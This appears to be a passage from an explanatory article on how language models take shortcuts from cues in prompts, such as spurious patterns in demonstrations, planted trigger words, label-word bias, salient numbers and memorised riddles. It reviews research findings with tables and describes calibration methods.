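A model can also pick up a shortcut from the prompt. The demonstrations in a few-shot prompt form a tiny dataset, where accidental patterns are common. Answer words such as "positive" and "negative" can cause errors too, because a model may favour one of them regardless of the review.

### Four examples fit many rules

Suppose a prompt for sorting film reviews contains these four demonstrations:

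| Review | Answer |
|---|---|
| We went on Tuesday and laughed from start to finish. | positive |
| A Tuesday matinee, and the best script in years. | positive |
| The plot made no sense and the jokes fell flat. | negative |
| Two hours of shouting with no story behind it. | negative |

As in the earlier example with exclamation marks, an accidental rule fits the examples as well as the intended one. Here the accidental rule could be "positive if the review mentions Tuesday" or "negative if the review contains the word 'no'". The Tuesday rule would wrongly label "I went on Tuesday and wished I had stayed at home" as positive.

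Coincidences like this are likely in a short prompt. If half of all reviews have a feature that is unrelated to the verdict, the chance that it lines up perfectly with four labels, in one direction or the other, is $2 \times (1/2)^4$, or one in eight. Out of a hundred independent features like this, about twelve would fit. With sixteen demonstrations, the chance falls to about one in 33,000. More demonstrations remove most coincidences, but not patterns that come from how someone chose the examples, such as taking all the positive reviews from the same website.

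Ordinary training may do little to stop a model from relying on such patterns. Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, trained small models from scratch to classify bird photographs from labelled examples in the input. Water birds usually appeared against water and land birds against land. In the standard training setup, this pattern also held for the photograph to be classified, so relying on the background helped the model classify it. When the team instead trained models with the pattern in the examples but not in the photographs to be classified, the models did better on photographs that break the pattern. These were image models with about 80 million weights, so the result is only suggestive for language models.

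### Planted triggers

*Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* tests how readily language models follow an accidental pattern. The researchers added a trigger unrelated to the task to demonstrations with one label. They then added it to test items with the other label, so that following the pattern would give the wrong answer, and measured how far accuracy fell.

The triggers included strings of letters ("cf"), symbols, common words ("water"), rare words ("solipsism"), a neutral sentence and a style of writing. In the main experiments, the team put either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." at the end of the text, and included four demonstrations in the prompt. They tested two older families of models, GPT-2 and OPT, on two sets of film reviews and one of product reviews. They also tested the OPT models on detecting offensive language. The table gives averages over these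 datasets.

| Model | Accuracy without triggers (%) | Drop with a word (points) | Drop with a sentence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 base | 51.1 | 1.0 | 18.3 |
| GPT-2 large | 62.3 | 33.7 | 50.2 |
| OPT-1.3B | 84.1 | 8.8 | 29.6 |
| OPT-2.7B | 82.7 | 5.4 | 30.9 |
| OPT-6.7B | 86.8 | 9.4 | 29.5 |
| OPT-13B | 90.0 | 18.9 | 32.9 |

On one set of film reviews, the word trigger cut GPT-2 large's accuracy from 63% to 22%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The extra word could have changed the meaning of the text or confused the model, so the team ran two controls. When the trigger appeared only in the demonstrations, accuracy mostly changed by less than 5 points, and when it appeared only in the test items, accuracy changed by less than 4. The large drops occurred only when the trigger was in both, as one would expect if the models had learned the link between trigger and label from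 the prompt.

The evidence is mixed for the paper's best-known claim, that larger models rely more on shortcuts. GPT-2 base scored barely above chance even without a trigger, so its small drop with the word trigger may only mean that it had learned little from the demonstrations. Among the OPT models, the word trigger reduced performance most in the largest, but the sentence trigger reduced it by about the same amount at every size. On product reviews, the sentence trigger lowered OPT-13B's score by 35 points and each smaller OPT model's score by at least 49.

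The team also reports the size trend for information extraction, but the OPT results do not support it. The models had to find a film director's name in a sentence. In the demonstrations, the sign "##" surrounded the director's name, while in the test sentences it surrounded an actor's. When the trigger was a word instead, the drop shrank from 15.6 points for OPT-1.3B to 6.6 for OPT-13B. Drops were generally smaller than in classification, possibly because the trigger had no fixed position.

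Position mattered in classification too, with triggers doing the most damage at the end of the text and the least at a random place. Repeating a trigger word up to eight times increased the effect. The kind of word or symbol made little difference for most models, although symbols had an unusually strong effect on GPT-2 base and rare words had a slightly stronger effect on the OPT models. Text in the style of Shakespeare or the Bible also worked as a trigger, so a trigger doesn't have to be a particular word.

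A single example can be enough to create a shortcut. In prompts with eight demonstrations, a trigger in just one of them caused a larger drop in accuracy than a trigger in four. The team found this surprising and does not explain it. Increasing the number of demonstrations from two to eight generally reduced the drop, in line with the arithmetic above. Choosing demonstrations that gave high accuracy on ordinary items did not protect the models, so someone who tests a prompt only on ordinary reviews could pick one that teaches a shortcut.

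### Which rule does a model choose?

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) tested which of two rules a model follows when both fit the demonstrations equally well. It used more natural features than planted triggers, which are artificial cues in conspicuous places. In one prompt, the reviews labeled 1 were all positive and about films, and those labeled 0 were all negative and about restaurants, so the labels could stand for either sentiment or topic. Given a positive restaurant review, a model would answer 1 if it was following sentiment and 0 if it was following topic.

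Each prompt had sixteen demonstrations, and each test had 1,200 items for which the two rules gave different labels. The team compared the original GPT-3 with text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version. For film and restaurant reviews, both models strongly favoured sentiment over length, final punctuation, capital letters or the presence of a word such as "food". In the prompt described above, GPT-3 favoured sentiment over topic by 92.4% to 7.6%. Adding the sentence "Classify based on the topic" reversed the preference, with 98.9% for topic.

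A model can favour sentiment overall and still make extra mistakes because of a trigger, so these results need not contradict the planted-trigger experiments. OPT-13B still got about 75% of one set of film reviews right when the trigger word pointed to the wrong label, which Si and colleagues would count as a clear preference for sentiment. Si and colleagues also used larger models, four times as many demonstrations per prompt, and cue words that could appear anywhere in the text.

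Preferences differed for natural language inference. GPT-3 sorted by genre (government documents or fiction, for example) on 88% of conflict items and by whether the two sentences shared their words on 70%. Text-davinci-002 favoured entailment over every competing feature, though it still gave the shortcut's answer on 27% to 40% of items. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have exposed it to similar tasks. That would make it better at guessing the intended task, but not necessarily at resisting shortcuts.

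The team then tried four ways of pointing the models to the intended task. They replaced the labels 0 and 1 with meaningful words, added an instruction, added an explanation after each demonstration, or changed half of the demonstrations to contradict the competing rule. The table shows the percentage of conflict items on which the models gave the intended answer, averaged over inference, question answering and toxic comment detection.

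| Prompt | GPT-3 | Text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations with labels 0 and 1 | 39.5 | 59.1 |
| Meaningful label words | 51.4 | 66.2 |
| Instruction | 41.1 | 71.3 |
| Explanations | 53.9 | 66.0 |
| Half the demonstrations contradict the competing rule | 52.4 | 68.5 |

Instructions barely helped GPT-3 and helped text-davinci-002 the most. Neither model scored close to 100%, even when eight of the sixteen demonstrations ruled out the shortcut. Some of the remaining errors probably didn't come from shortcuts. Every item had only two possible answers, so any mistake counted as following the competing rule, and a model that could not do the task at all would have scored about 50%.

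It was also hard to steer the models towards some features. Telling text-davinci-002 to sort inference items by genre raised its use of genre by more than 40 points, but telling it to sort them by shared words lowered its use of shared words by 4 points. An instruction seems to work best when it names a property that the model already uses or has no strong preference about, so an instruction to ignore a cue may not always work.

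### Topics as cues

The cue can be a topic rather than a particular word. *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of demonstrations that label praise for burgers and salsa positive and complaints about other things negative. A model may then label a complaint about a "Thai steak" positive because it is about food, even though it contains none of the food words from the demonstrations.

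To measure this, they compared accuracy on texts with and without the topic. Let $\Delta_1$ be the accuracy on positive texts that mention the topic minus the accuracy on positive texts that do not, and let $\Delta_0$ be the same difference for negative texts. The bias is

$$\text{Bias} = \Delta_1 - \Delta_0.$$

If mentioning food makes a model more likely to answer "positive", accuracy rises on positive texts about food and falls on negative ones, so the bias is above zero. This bias may not show up in overall accuracy, because the gain on one label offsets the loss on the other.

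The team tested GPT-3.5 with eight demonstrations. In the skewed prompts, the four demonstrations that mentioned the topic all had one label, and the four that didn't had the opposite label. In the balanced prompts, each label appeared equally often with and without the topic. Across twelve topics in four sets of reviews, the average magnitude of the bias was 4.4 points with skewed prompts and 3.6 points with balanced ones. For shoe size, the bias went from 1.0 to −2.6 when every demonstration that mentioned size was negative. For three of the twelve topics, including food in restaurant reviews, the skewed prompts produced less bias than the balanced ones.

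The skew in the demonstrations had only a small effect, and most of the measured bias was there without it. Some of it may come from the model's training. Some may not be bias at all, because negative reviews that mention a topic could be harder to classify than those that do not. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a few demonstrations are not enough to build a strong link between a topic and a label.

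Zhou and colleagues also tried to remove topic shortcuts by rebalancing the data, but only in fine-tuning. They asked ChatGPT to add the topic to texts with the less common label. For example, it added a sentence about a small café with limited choices to a negative review of a zoo. Fine-tuning a small model called DistilBERT on the expanded data cut the average bias from 4.9 to 2.7 points, while masking the ten words most closely associated with each topic only reduced it to 4.4. The same additions could go into a prompt's demonstrations. They did not test that, but their results with balanced prompts suggest it might not remove much of the bias.

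### Hindsight Neglect

Correct demonstrations can also mislead a model in a task that requires calculation. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (*Inverse Scaling*, 2023) ran a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. One of the eleven winners, Hindsight Neglect, asks whether a person was right to take a bet. The answer should depend on the bet's expected value, which is the average result if the person took it many times.

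In one item, David has a 94% chance of losing 50 dollars and a 6% chance of winning 5. The expected value is

$$0.94 \times (-50) + 0.06 \times 5 = -46.70,$$

so he should not have played. But he gets lucky and wins 5 dollars. The prompt begins with ten demonstrations, all with correct answers, in which people win the good bets and lose the bad ones. "Yes if the bet has a positive expected value" and "yes if the person ends up earning money" fit these examples equally well. Only the intended rule gives the right answer for David.

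The smallest models did about as well as chance. Many models trained with roughly $10^{22}$ or more arithmetic operations did worse than chance, which means they were following the outcome of the bet. McKenzie and colleagues think the smaller models could neither do the task nor pick up the accidental pattern, while larger ones could at least pick up the pattern. Song and colleagues connect the effect of size with evidence that larger models learn more from demonstrations, which would include the accidental patterns in them.

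Google's PaLM models got worse with size only up to a point and then improved, and GPT-4 did well. This may be because models become able to use the easy rule before the harder one. If so, larger models don't always take more shortcuts. The effect of size depends on which of the two rules a model has just become able to use, and results for models from 2022 or 2023 are a poor guide to much more capable ones.

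### When the demonstrations teach too little

In the cases so far, the models learned an unintended rule from the demonstrations. A model can also fail to learn the intended rule because it relies on the meanings it already associates with the words. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, call this the *demonstration shortcut*. Despite the name, it is closer to the instinctive shortcuts a model brings to the prompt than to the acquired ones.

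Their example uses GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, which had to label news articles as world, sports, business or technology. The correct label for one article, about video games, was technology. Without demonstrations, the model chose "world". The team then wrote two sets of demonstrations with the same labels in the same order. Most of the articles in one set were related to business, whatever their label, and those in the other were related to sport. One article in the business-themed set was about an investment conference in Vietnam and had the label "world". The model labelled the video games article "business" after the business-themed set and "sports" after the sports-themed one.

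To check whether this held beyond one article, they tested 100 articles, 25 for each label, with four themed sets of demonstrations. Each label had its highest average probability after the set with the matching theme. "Business" averaged 0.34 after the business-themed set and between 0.25 and 0.28 after the others, while "technology" averaged 0.28 after its own set and at most 0.21 after the others. The labels were equally common in every set, so label frequency could not have caused these differences. They must come from the content of the demonstration articles, although each theme had only one set, so some other difference between the sets could have contributed.

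A stricter test replaces the familiar labels with arbitrary ones, so the model can learn their meanings only from the demonstrations. Jang and colleagues did this with strings of digits on 27 datasets. GPT-J's average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.48 with ordinary labels to 0.40. They also cite work in which labels are swapped, so that a favourable review is labelled "negative". Smaller models have trouble learning the swapped meanings and continue to use the ordinary ones.

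Good demonstrations may therefore not be enough for the film review in which critics called the film "a complete waste of time". Even if a prompt included several reviews that quote critics and then disagree with them, each with the correct answer, a model could still treat the critics' words as negative because they usually are.

### Answers with a head start

The prompt's answer words can bias a model even when the demonstrations contain no misleading cue. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) identified three such biases in GPT-3. The model favours the most common answer in the demonstrations (*majority label bias*), answers near the end of the prompt (*recency bias*), and answers that are common in its training text (*common token bias*).

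The last demonstration's label could influence the answer more than the most common label did. After three positive demonstrations and a final negative one, the smallest GPT-3 model, with 2.7 billion weights, answered "negative" nearly 90% of the time. In another prompt, which had two demonstrations, reversing their order cut the model's accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%. When sorting encyclopedia entries into fourteen equally common categories without demonstrations, GPT-3 chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist". The model tended to choose categories whose names appear more often in books, with a correlation of 0.67.

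Repetitive Algebra, a task from McKenzie and colleagues' contest, tests whether models copy the most recent answer in the prompt. The prompt contains nine solved problems with the answer 39, then a tenth with the answer 35, then a question whose answer is 39. The larger models in some families copied the 35, but GPT-4 answered correctly almost every time.

These biases usually shift all of the model's answers in the same direction. In one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 gave most reviews a high probability of being positive, so the usual cutoff of 50% produced many false positives. A cutoff of 68% would have given 94% accuracy. Zhao and colleagues' method, *contextual calibration*, estimates the right correction without any labelled data:

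1. Keep the prompt as it is, but replace the review with an input that has no content, such as "N/A".
2. Record the probability of each answer. An unbiased model would give "positive" and "negative" 50% each.
3. For a real review, divide the probability of each answer by the probability that the same answer received for "N/A".
4. Choose the answer with the larger result.

Write $p_k$ for the probability of answer $k$ given the review, and $c_k$ for its probability given "N/A". Rescaled so that they add up to one, the corrected probabilities are

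$$q_k = \frac{p_k / c_k}{\sum_j p_j / c_j}.$$

With one of the paper's prompts, GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 61.8% when the input was just "N/A". As a made-up example, suppose it then gives "positive" a probability of 55% for a real review.

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for "N/A" | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| Probability for the review | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Review divided by "N/A" | 0.89 | 1.18 |
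| Rescaled to add up to one | 0.43 | 0.57 |

The answer changes from "positive" to "negative". With two labels, the method is the same as moving the cutoff from 50% to 61.8%.

Zhao and colleagues averaged over three inputs without content: "N/A", an empty text and a marker for a missing word. With four demonstrations, calibration raised accuracy on film reviews from 59.1% to 79.9% for the smallest GPT-3 and from 93.6% to 94.3% for the largest. Without demonstrations, it raised the largest model's accuracy in sorting news articles from 43.9% to 73.9%. In a few other settings, calibration lowered accuracy slightly.

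Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers*, studied the same problem without demonstrations. A label word such as "good" may have a high probability because it is a common word rather than because it fits the review. They multiplied each label word's probability by a weight and compared three ways of setting the weights. The *null-input* method uses an empty text, much as Zhao and colleagues did. *Prior matching* runs the model on many unlabelled texts and adjusts the weights until each label appears in its answers as often as it should. The third method uses the correct labels to find the best weights, which gives an upper limit. The table gives the accuracy of Flan-T5-large, averaged over many prompts and choices of label words.

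| Weights | Film reviews (IMDb) | Inference (SNLI) | Question pairs (Quora) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 45.2 | 65.4 |
| Null input | 92.1 | 75.2 | 77.4 |
| Prior matching | 93.1 | 78.5 | 79.1 |
| Best possible | 93.5 | 79.4 | 82.3 |

The gain was largest for inference, where the model had rarely chosen the neutral label. Much of the failure on this task came from the label words, so the average accuracy of 45% understated Flan-T5's ability. An experimenter who attributes every wrong answer to a shortcut in the passage could likewise overlook the effect of the label words. Flan-T5 had already learned similar tasks during instruction tuning, so weights may help less with a task that is new to the model.

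### What calibration cannot correct

The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the bias, and no input is completely neutral. When Zhao and colleagues tried different inputs on film reviews, accuracy ranged from 69.1% with the word "the" to 79.4% with "the man.", compared with 66.5% without calibration. Prior matching avoids this problem but requires knowing how common each label is. If 90% of the reviews are positive and the method assumes 50%, it will change many correct answers to wrong ones.

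Jang and colleagues argue that "N/A" also fails to capture the influence of the demonstrations' content. Their method removes the label from each demonstration in turn and has the model classify it using the others as examples. It then repeats this with the demonstration's words in random order, to capture the influence of the individual words. The average of all these answers replaces the "N/A" probabilities in the formula above. For GPT-J, this raised the average F1 score from 0.48 to 0.60 with ordinary labels and from 0.40 to 0.49 with strings of digits. When the team used "N/A" in place of the shuffled words, the scores were 0.49 and 0.38, hardly different from no calibration. *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models (2024)* also treats common-token bias as only part of the problem. It adds an "association bias", predicted to arise when a model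 has to judge the opinion about one aspect of a restaurant or product.

All these methods apply the same correction to every input, so they can't fix a shortcut that depends on a phrase in a particular review. Suppose a model gives the positive review that quotes the critics a 20% probability of being positive, and gives a mildly worded negative review 30%. With two labels, calibration moves the cutoff but doesn't change the order of the reviews, so any cutoff low enough to label the first review positive also mislabels the second. Measuring bias with the input "N/A" also misses the influence of "a complete waste of time", because that input doesn't contain the phrase.

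Si and colleagues' results fit this. They calibrated the labels with Zhao and colleagues' method and put the demonstrations in random order, but GPT-3 still sorted inference items by genre and shared words.

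## Do recent models still answer from a phrase?

The experiments so far mostly used older models, but in early 2026 many newer ones failed a simple question that spread online. The user wants to wash a car, says that the car wash is 50 metres away, and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models advise walking because the distance is short, but the user should drive because the car has to get to the car wash.

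The words "50 metres away" are a cue for walking, because people usually walk such a short distance. As in TrapQA's question about the trailer, the prompt doesn't state the requirement that overrides the cue, so the model has to infer it from the purpose of the trip.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked 53 models the question for Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one service. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single call, 42 chose "walk" and 11 chose "drive". He then called each model ten more times and found that some of the right answers had been luck.

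| Right answers out of ten | Number of models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite |
| 7 or 8 | 3 | GPT-5, GLM-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2.5 |
| 0 | 33 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, all Llama and Mistral models |

Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small, older model, answered correctly on every call, while the much stronger GPT-5.2 answered incorrectly on every call. A single question is therefore a poor measure of general ability. Some right answers had bad reasons. On the first call, Perplexity's Sonar chose driving because walking burns calories and producing food takes energy. In the ten later calls, it gave the same argument but chose walking every time.

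### Is the car-wash question a trick?

Asking whether to walk or drive implies that both are possible. A listener might therefore assume that the car is already at the car wash, or that the user only wants to see how long the queue is. Under either assumption, "walk" is a reasonable reply to an odd question.

Opper had a survey company put the same question, with the same two options, to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive", the intended answer. The rest gave the models' answer, but the survey doesn't show whether they understood the question differently or just answered in a hurry. Over ten calls, only seven of the 53 models chose "drive" more often than the people surveyed.

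The models' stated reasons are better evidence of whether they assumed the car was already at the car wash. An answer based on that assumption could have mentioned it, but according to Wunderlich the wrong answers cited the short distance, fuel savings and environmental benefits. One exception was Claude Opus 4.5, which advised walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. That advice makes sense only if the car is already there. This evidence is not conclusive, because a model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer.

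Stating in the question that the car is parked at home would rule out the reading under which the models' answer is reasonable. But it would also draw attention to the car's location, which the models overlook. A correct answer would then show that a model can use this fact when it is stated, but not that it would account for it otherwise.

### Impossible tasks full of numbers

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, built a benchmark called SaliTrap to test for this kind of error, which they call *salience bias*. Prominent details, especially numbers, lead a model to start calculating and overlook a condition that the task depends on. SaliTrap has 1,145 items, each describing a task that cannot work. In one, a worker has to carry 300 kilograms of sand by hand in an open funnel, but the sand would run straight out. The user gives the distance, the walking speed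 and the price per trip, and asks how many trips the job will take and what it will cost. In another, the user plans to pay a supermarket with amusement park tokens.

To avoid the trap, a model has to point out the problem and decline to do the calculation. The table gives results for seven of the twelve models, as percentages of all items.

| Model | Avoided the trap | Noticed the problem but did the task anyway | Never raised the problem |
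|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8 | 13.5 | 31.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5 | 21.7 | 32.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.7 | 22.9 | 49.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1 | 44.0 | 28.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 | 16.1 | 59.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.4 | 33.2 | 51.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.8 | 23.8 | 59.0 |

The last column comes closest to measuring a shortcut, because those answers show no sign that the model took the obstacle into account. GLM-5.1 has the lowest figure there, although it avoided the trap only about half as often as Claude Opus 4.7. It often warned the user and then did the calculation anyway. That may be unhelpful, but it is a different failure from ignoring the obstacle, as a model does when it advises someone to walk to a car wash.

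Wu and colleagues also have a category for answers that identify the problem only after starting the calculation. Based on their other figures, about 12% of Claude Opus 4.7's answers fall into this category, which would bring its total to 111%. The avoidance rate therefore probably includes some of these late answers.

None of these rates estimates how often models fail in ordinary use. While building the benchmark, the team tried draft items on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. If the model detected the problem in an item, Claude rewrote the item to hide it better, and the team kept only items that had produced a failure. Wu and colleagues say that the aim was to expose weaknesses. They report no human scores, so it is unclear how many people would miss the same problems.

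The items contain six irrelevant numbers on average, and models avoided fewer traps in items with more of them. This held for all four types of impossible task in the benchmark. However, the items with more irrelevant numbers may also have been harder in other ways. Adding irrelevant numbers to the same item and asking again would be a better test.

Wu and colleagues argue that models have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it. They took the items on which four models had noticed the problem and carried on, removed the story, and asked only whether the central action was possible. The models now answered correctly 90% to 97% of the time. But they had already shown that they knew about the problem in these cases. The experiment left out the more interesting cases, where a model never raised the problem, and some of those failures could still come from missing knowledge.

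The team also tried adding an instruction before each item. The most effective instruction was to check first whether the tools and conditions allowed the task. It raised GLM-5.1's avoidance rate from 25.9% to 57.4% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 13.4% to 42.5%. The share of answers that never mentioned the problem fell from 27.1% to 0.4% for GLM-5.1 and from 43.0% to 5.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A stricter format, which required a one-sentence verdict before anything else, helped less. Every task in the benchmark is impossible, so the experiment does not show whether these instructions also make models object to feasible tasks.

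### Riddles without the trick

Familiar wording can also act as a cue. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that his horse is called Friday. If the riddle is changed so that he leaves on Monday, there is no puzzle, because Monday is three days after Friday. A model that still mentions the horse has responded to the original riddle instead of the changed version.

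Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, made 30 such pairs by changing a few words in riddles from the internet. They gave each version to nine models ten times and accepted any answer that solved the problem logically, even if it wasn't the intended one. They also gave 100 adults six items each. All figures are percentages.

| | Right on genuine riddles | Right on altered riddles | Riddles recalled almost word for word |
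|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
| Average of nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 | 25 |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 | not tested |

The models did worse on the altered riddles than on the genuine ones, even though the altered riddles are much simpler, while people did better on them. The models had looked for wordplay or some other trick in 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better than the larger Claude Opus 4.6 on the altered riddles but worse on the genuine ones.

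The last column comes from a memory test in which each model had to continue a genuine riddle word for word from its first 40%. Models that could recite more of the riddles also solved more of them. For individual riddles, a one-standard-deviation increase in a model's recall raised the odds of a right answer by 43% on the genuine riddle and lowered them by 24% on the altered version.

Memorising a riddle does not always lead to the mistake, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, but its score fell by only 10 points on the altered versions, while Claude's fell by 63.

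The human comparison is not fully direct because the team left out answers from people who already knew the riddle. The remaining participants had no memorised solution to resist. Someone who had heard the cowboy riddle many times might also answer with the name of the horse. The 80.5% does show that the altered questions make sense to a fresh reader, which is evidence against the concern that they are too ambiguous to score.

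### Familiar problems with a changed condition

Puzzles that need several steps of logic produce similar errors. *Phantom Recall* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants with different answers. In one variant, a man has to measure out 4 litres to escape, but one of his jugs already holds exactly 4 litres, so he doesn't need to pour anything. The stronger models were close to perfect on the original puzzles, but the best score on the variants was 59.7%, from OpenAI's o3. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 54.4%, GPT-4o 29.5%, and the five small open models between 22% and 50%.

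Some of the gap comes from how the puzzles were worded and scored. One variant describes three ants that "randomly pick the clockwise direction" and asks for the probability that two of them collide. The official answer is zero, since they all go the same way. The models answered three quarters, the answer to the original puzzle, and one response explicitly interpreted the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". The wording is odd enough to make that a fair guess. The scoring also counted plausible answers as wrong if they didn't match the official one.

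Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested a new prompt that told models to read the problem twice, solve it in steps, check the result, and avoid memorised solutions and unstated assumptions. This raised the five open models' scores by 4.7 to 10.1 points, and the best of them rose from 49.7% to 56.4%. They also reworded 43 open-ended variants to narrow the choice of answers. For example, instead of asking how a dog crossed a river and stayed dry, they asked whether it was more likely that the river was frozen or the dog was bald. They kept revising these questions until the models' answers no longer looked ambiguous, so success on them would be weak evidence that clearer wording helps in general.

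If a changed condition looks like a typing error, a model might correct it and answer the question it thinks the user meant. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation with 158 pairs of simple text problems in Chinese. In one original problem, two cars set off towards each other from cities 300 kilometres apart. In the altered version they drive away from each other, so they never meet, but the question still asks when they will.

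Averaged over all the models, accuracy was 52 points lower on the altered problems. Adding a note that the problem contained no mistakes and should be taken literally reduced the gap only to 47 points. OpenAI's o1 gained more than most, rising from 29.9% to 41.0% on the altered problems, but it scored 86% on the originals with or without the note. Some of the failures therefore occurred because models corrected what they took to be typing errors, but most did not. The note also lowered several models' scores on the original problems, because they began to quibble over ordinary words. For example, a model asked whether a game was fair might dispute the meaning of "fairness".

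### Longer reasoning and newer models

Many recent models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to catch a mistaken first impression. The best way to measure its effect is to run the same model with and without it. Yan and colleagues did so for two models:

| Model | Original problems | Altered problems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without long reasoning | 77.3 | 26.8 |
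| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with long reasoning | 80.0 | 25.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, without long reasoning | 73.7 | 21.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, with long reasoning | 81.9 | 23.8 |

Long reasoning helped with the original problems but made almost no difference to the altered ones. On the car-wash question, however, the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten, while the ordinary version was never right. The "thinking" version of Kimi K2 was right only two times out of ten. The benefit of reasoning also varied between models in TrapQA.

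Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also report a large advantage for "thinking" models, but they compare different models, such as o3 and GPT-4o. Other differences between the two could explain some or all of the 30-point gap. When the small Qwen model was wrong, its reasoning averaged 51 steps, compared with 5 to 9 for the other open models. If a model starts from the standard version of a puzzle, extra steps may only develop the wrong solution further. Fascendini and colleagues report that none of their models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, used long reasoning, so it isn't always necessary.

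Claude Opus 4.6 failed to mention the problem on 41.1% of SaliTrap items, compared with 31.1% for its successor, Opus 4.7. The rate fell from 37.1% for GPT-5.4 to 32.4% for GPT-5.5. These figures probably understate the progress, because SaliTrap chose items that had fooled models including Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but did not use their predecessors to select items. However, DeepSeek-V4-Pro avoided fewer traps than the older DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so these rates may no longer describe their best ones.

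### Semantic leakage

A word can also influence a model's output when the task has no right answer. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, gave GPT-4o the sentence "He likes yellow" and asked it to complete "He works as a". It answered "school bus driver". They call it *semantic leakage* when the meaning of a word in the prompt unduly influences what the model writes.

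To measure it, they paired each of 109 prompts with a control. For "He likes koalas. His favorite food is", the control was just the second sentence. They then compared the two completions with the word "koalas", using software that scores how similar two texts are in meaning. Write $s_{\text{test}}$ for the similarity of the full prompt's completion to the word, and $s_{\text{control}}$ for that of the control's completion. Each pair receives a score:

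$$\ell = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_{\text{test}} > s_{\text{control}} \\ 0.5 & \text{if } s_{\text{test}} = s_{\text{control}} \\ 0 & \text{if } s_{\text{test}} < s_{\text{control}} \end{cases}$$

The *leak rate* is the average score as a percentage. If the word has no influence, the two completions are equally likely to be closer to it, so the expected rate is 50%.

All thirteen models, from the GPT and Llama families, scored above 50% on each of three similarity measures. GPT-4o scored between 70% and 85%, depending on the measure. Instruction-tuned Llama models generally leaked more than their base versions. For the largest Llama 3 model, two people who did not know the purpose of the study made the same comparisons by hand. Their judgements gave a rate of 67%, below the automatic scores of 71% to 77%.

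The leak rate can be higher than the share of completions that the word visibly influenced. If the word influences a share $\lambda$ of completions, always making them closer to the word, and the rest split evenly, the leak rate is $\lambda + (1-\lambda)/2$, so a rate of 77% corresponds to a $\lambda$ of 54%. The measure also ignores the size of the difference, so a slight resemblance to the word counts as much as an obvious one, such as GPT-4o's suggestion of a plate of eucalyptus leaves for the man who likes koalas.

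Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested whether models are making a crude inference about the person, such as that someone who likes yellow is drawn to yellow vehicles, by giving the preference to somebody else. One of their prompts says that Henry likes koalas and then asks for *Michael's* favourite food. They tested 246 concepts on nine models, eight small open ones and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every model's leak rate stayed above 50% when the concept belonged to another person, and four of the nine leaked more than when it belonged to the person in question.

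The film review has a similar structure, since "a complete waste of time" is the critics' opinion and the question is about the reviewer's. If a word affects the output no matter whom it describes, attributing the phrase to someone else may do little to reduce how strongly it biases the model towards "negative".

Leakage is weaker evidence of a fault than the car-wash answers. Nothing in the prompt determines Michael's favourite food, so no completion is wrong. Neighbouring sentences in ordinary writing tend to share a theme, and a model that has learned this will continue a text about koalas with something related. Changing the name shows that the model isn't relying on a profile of one person, but it doesn't rule out this tendency. Gonen and colleagues accept that leakage may be harmless or even welcome in some uses. They suggest only that it might lead to wrong answers when a strong association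 outweighs a more relevant part of a question.

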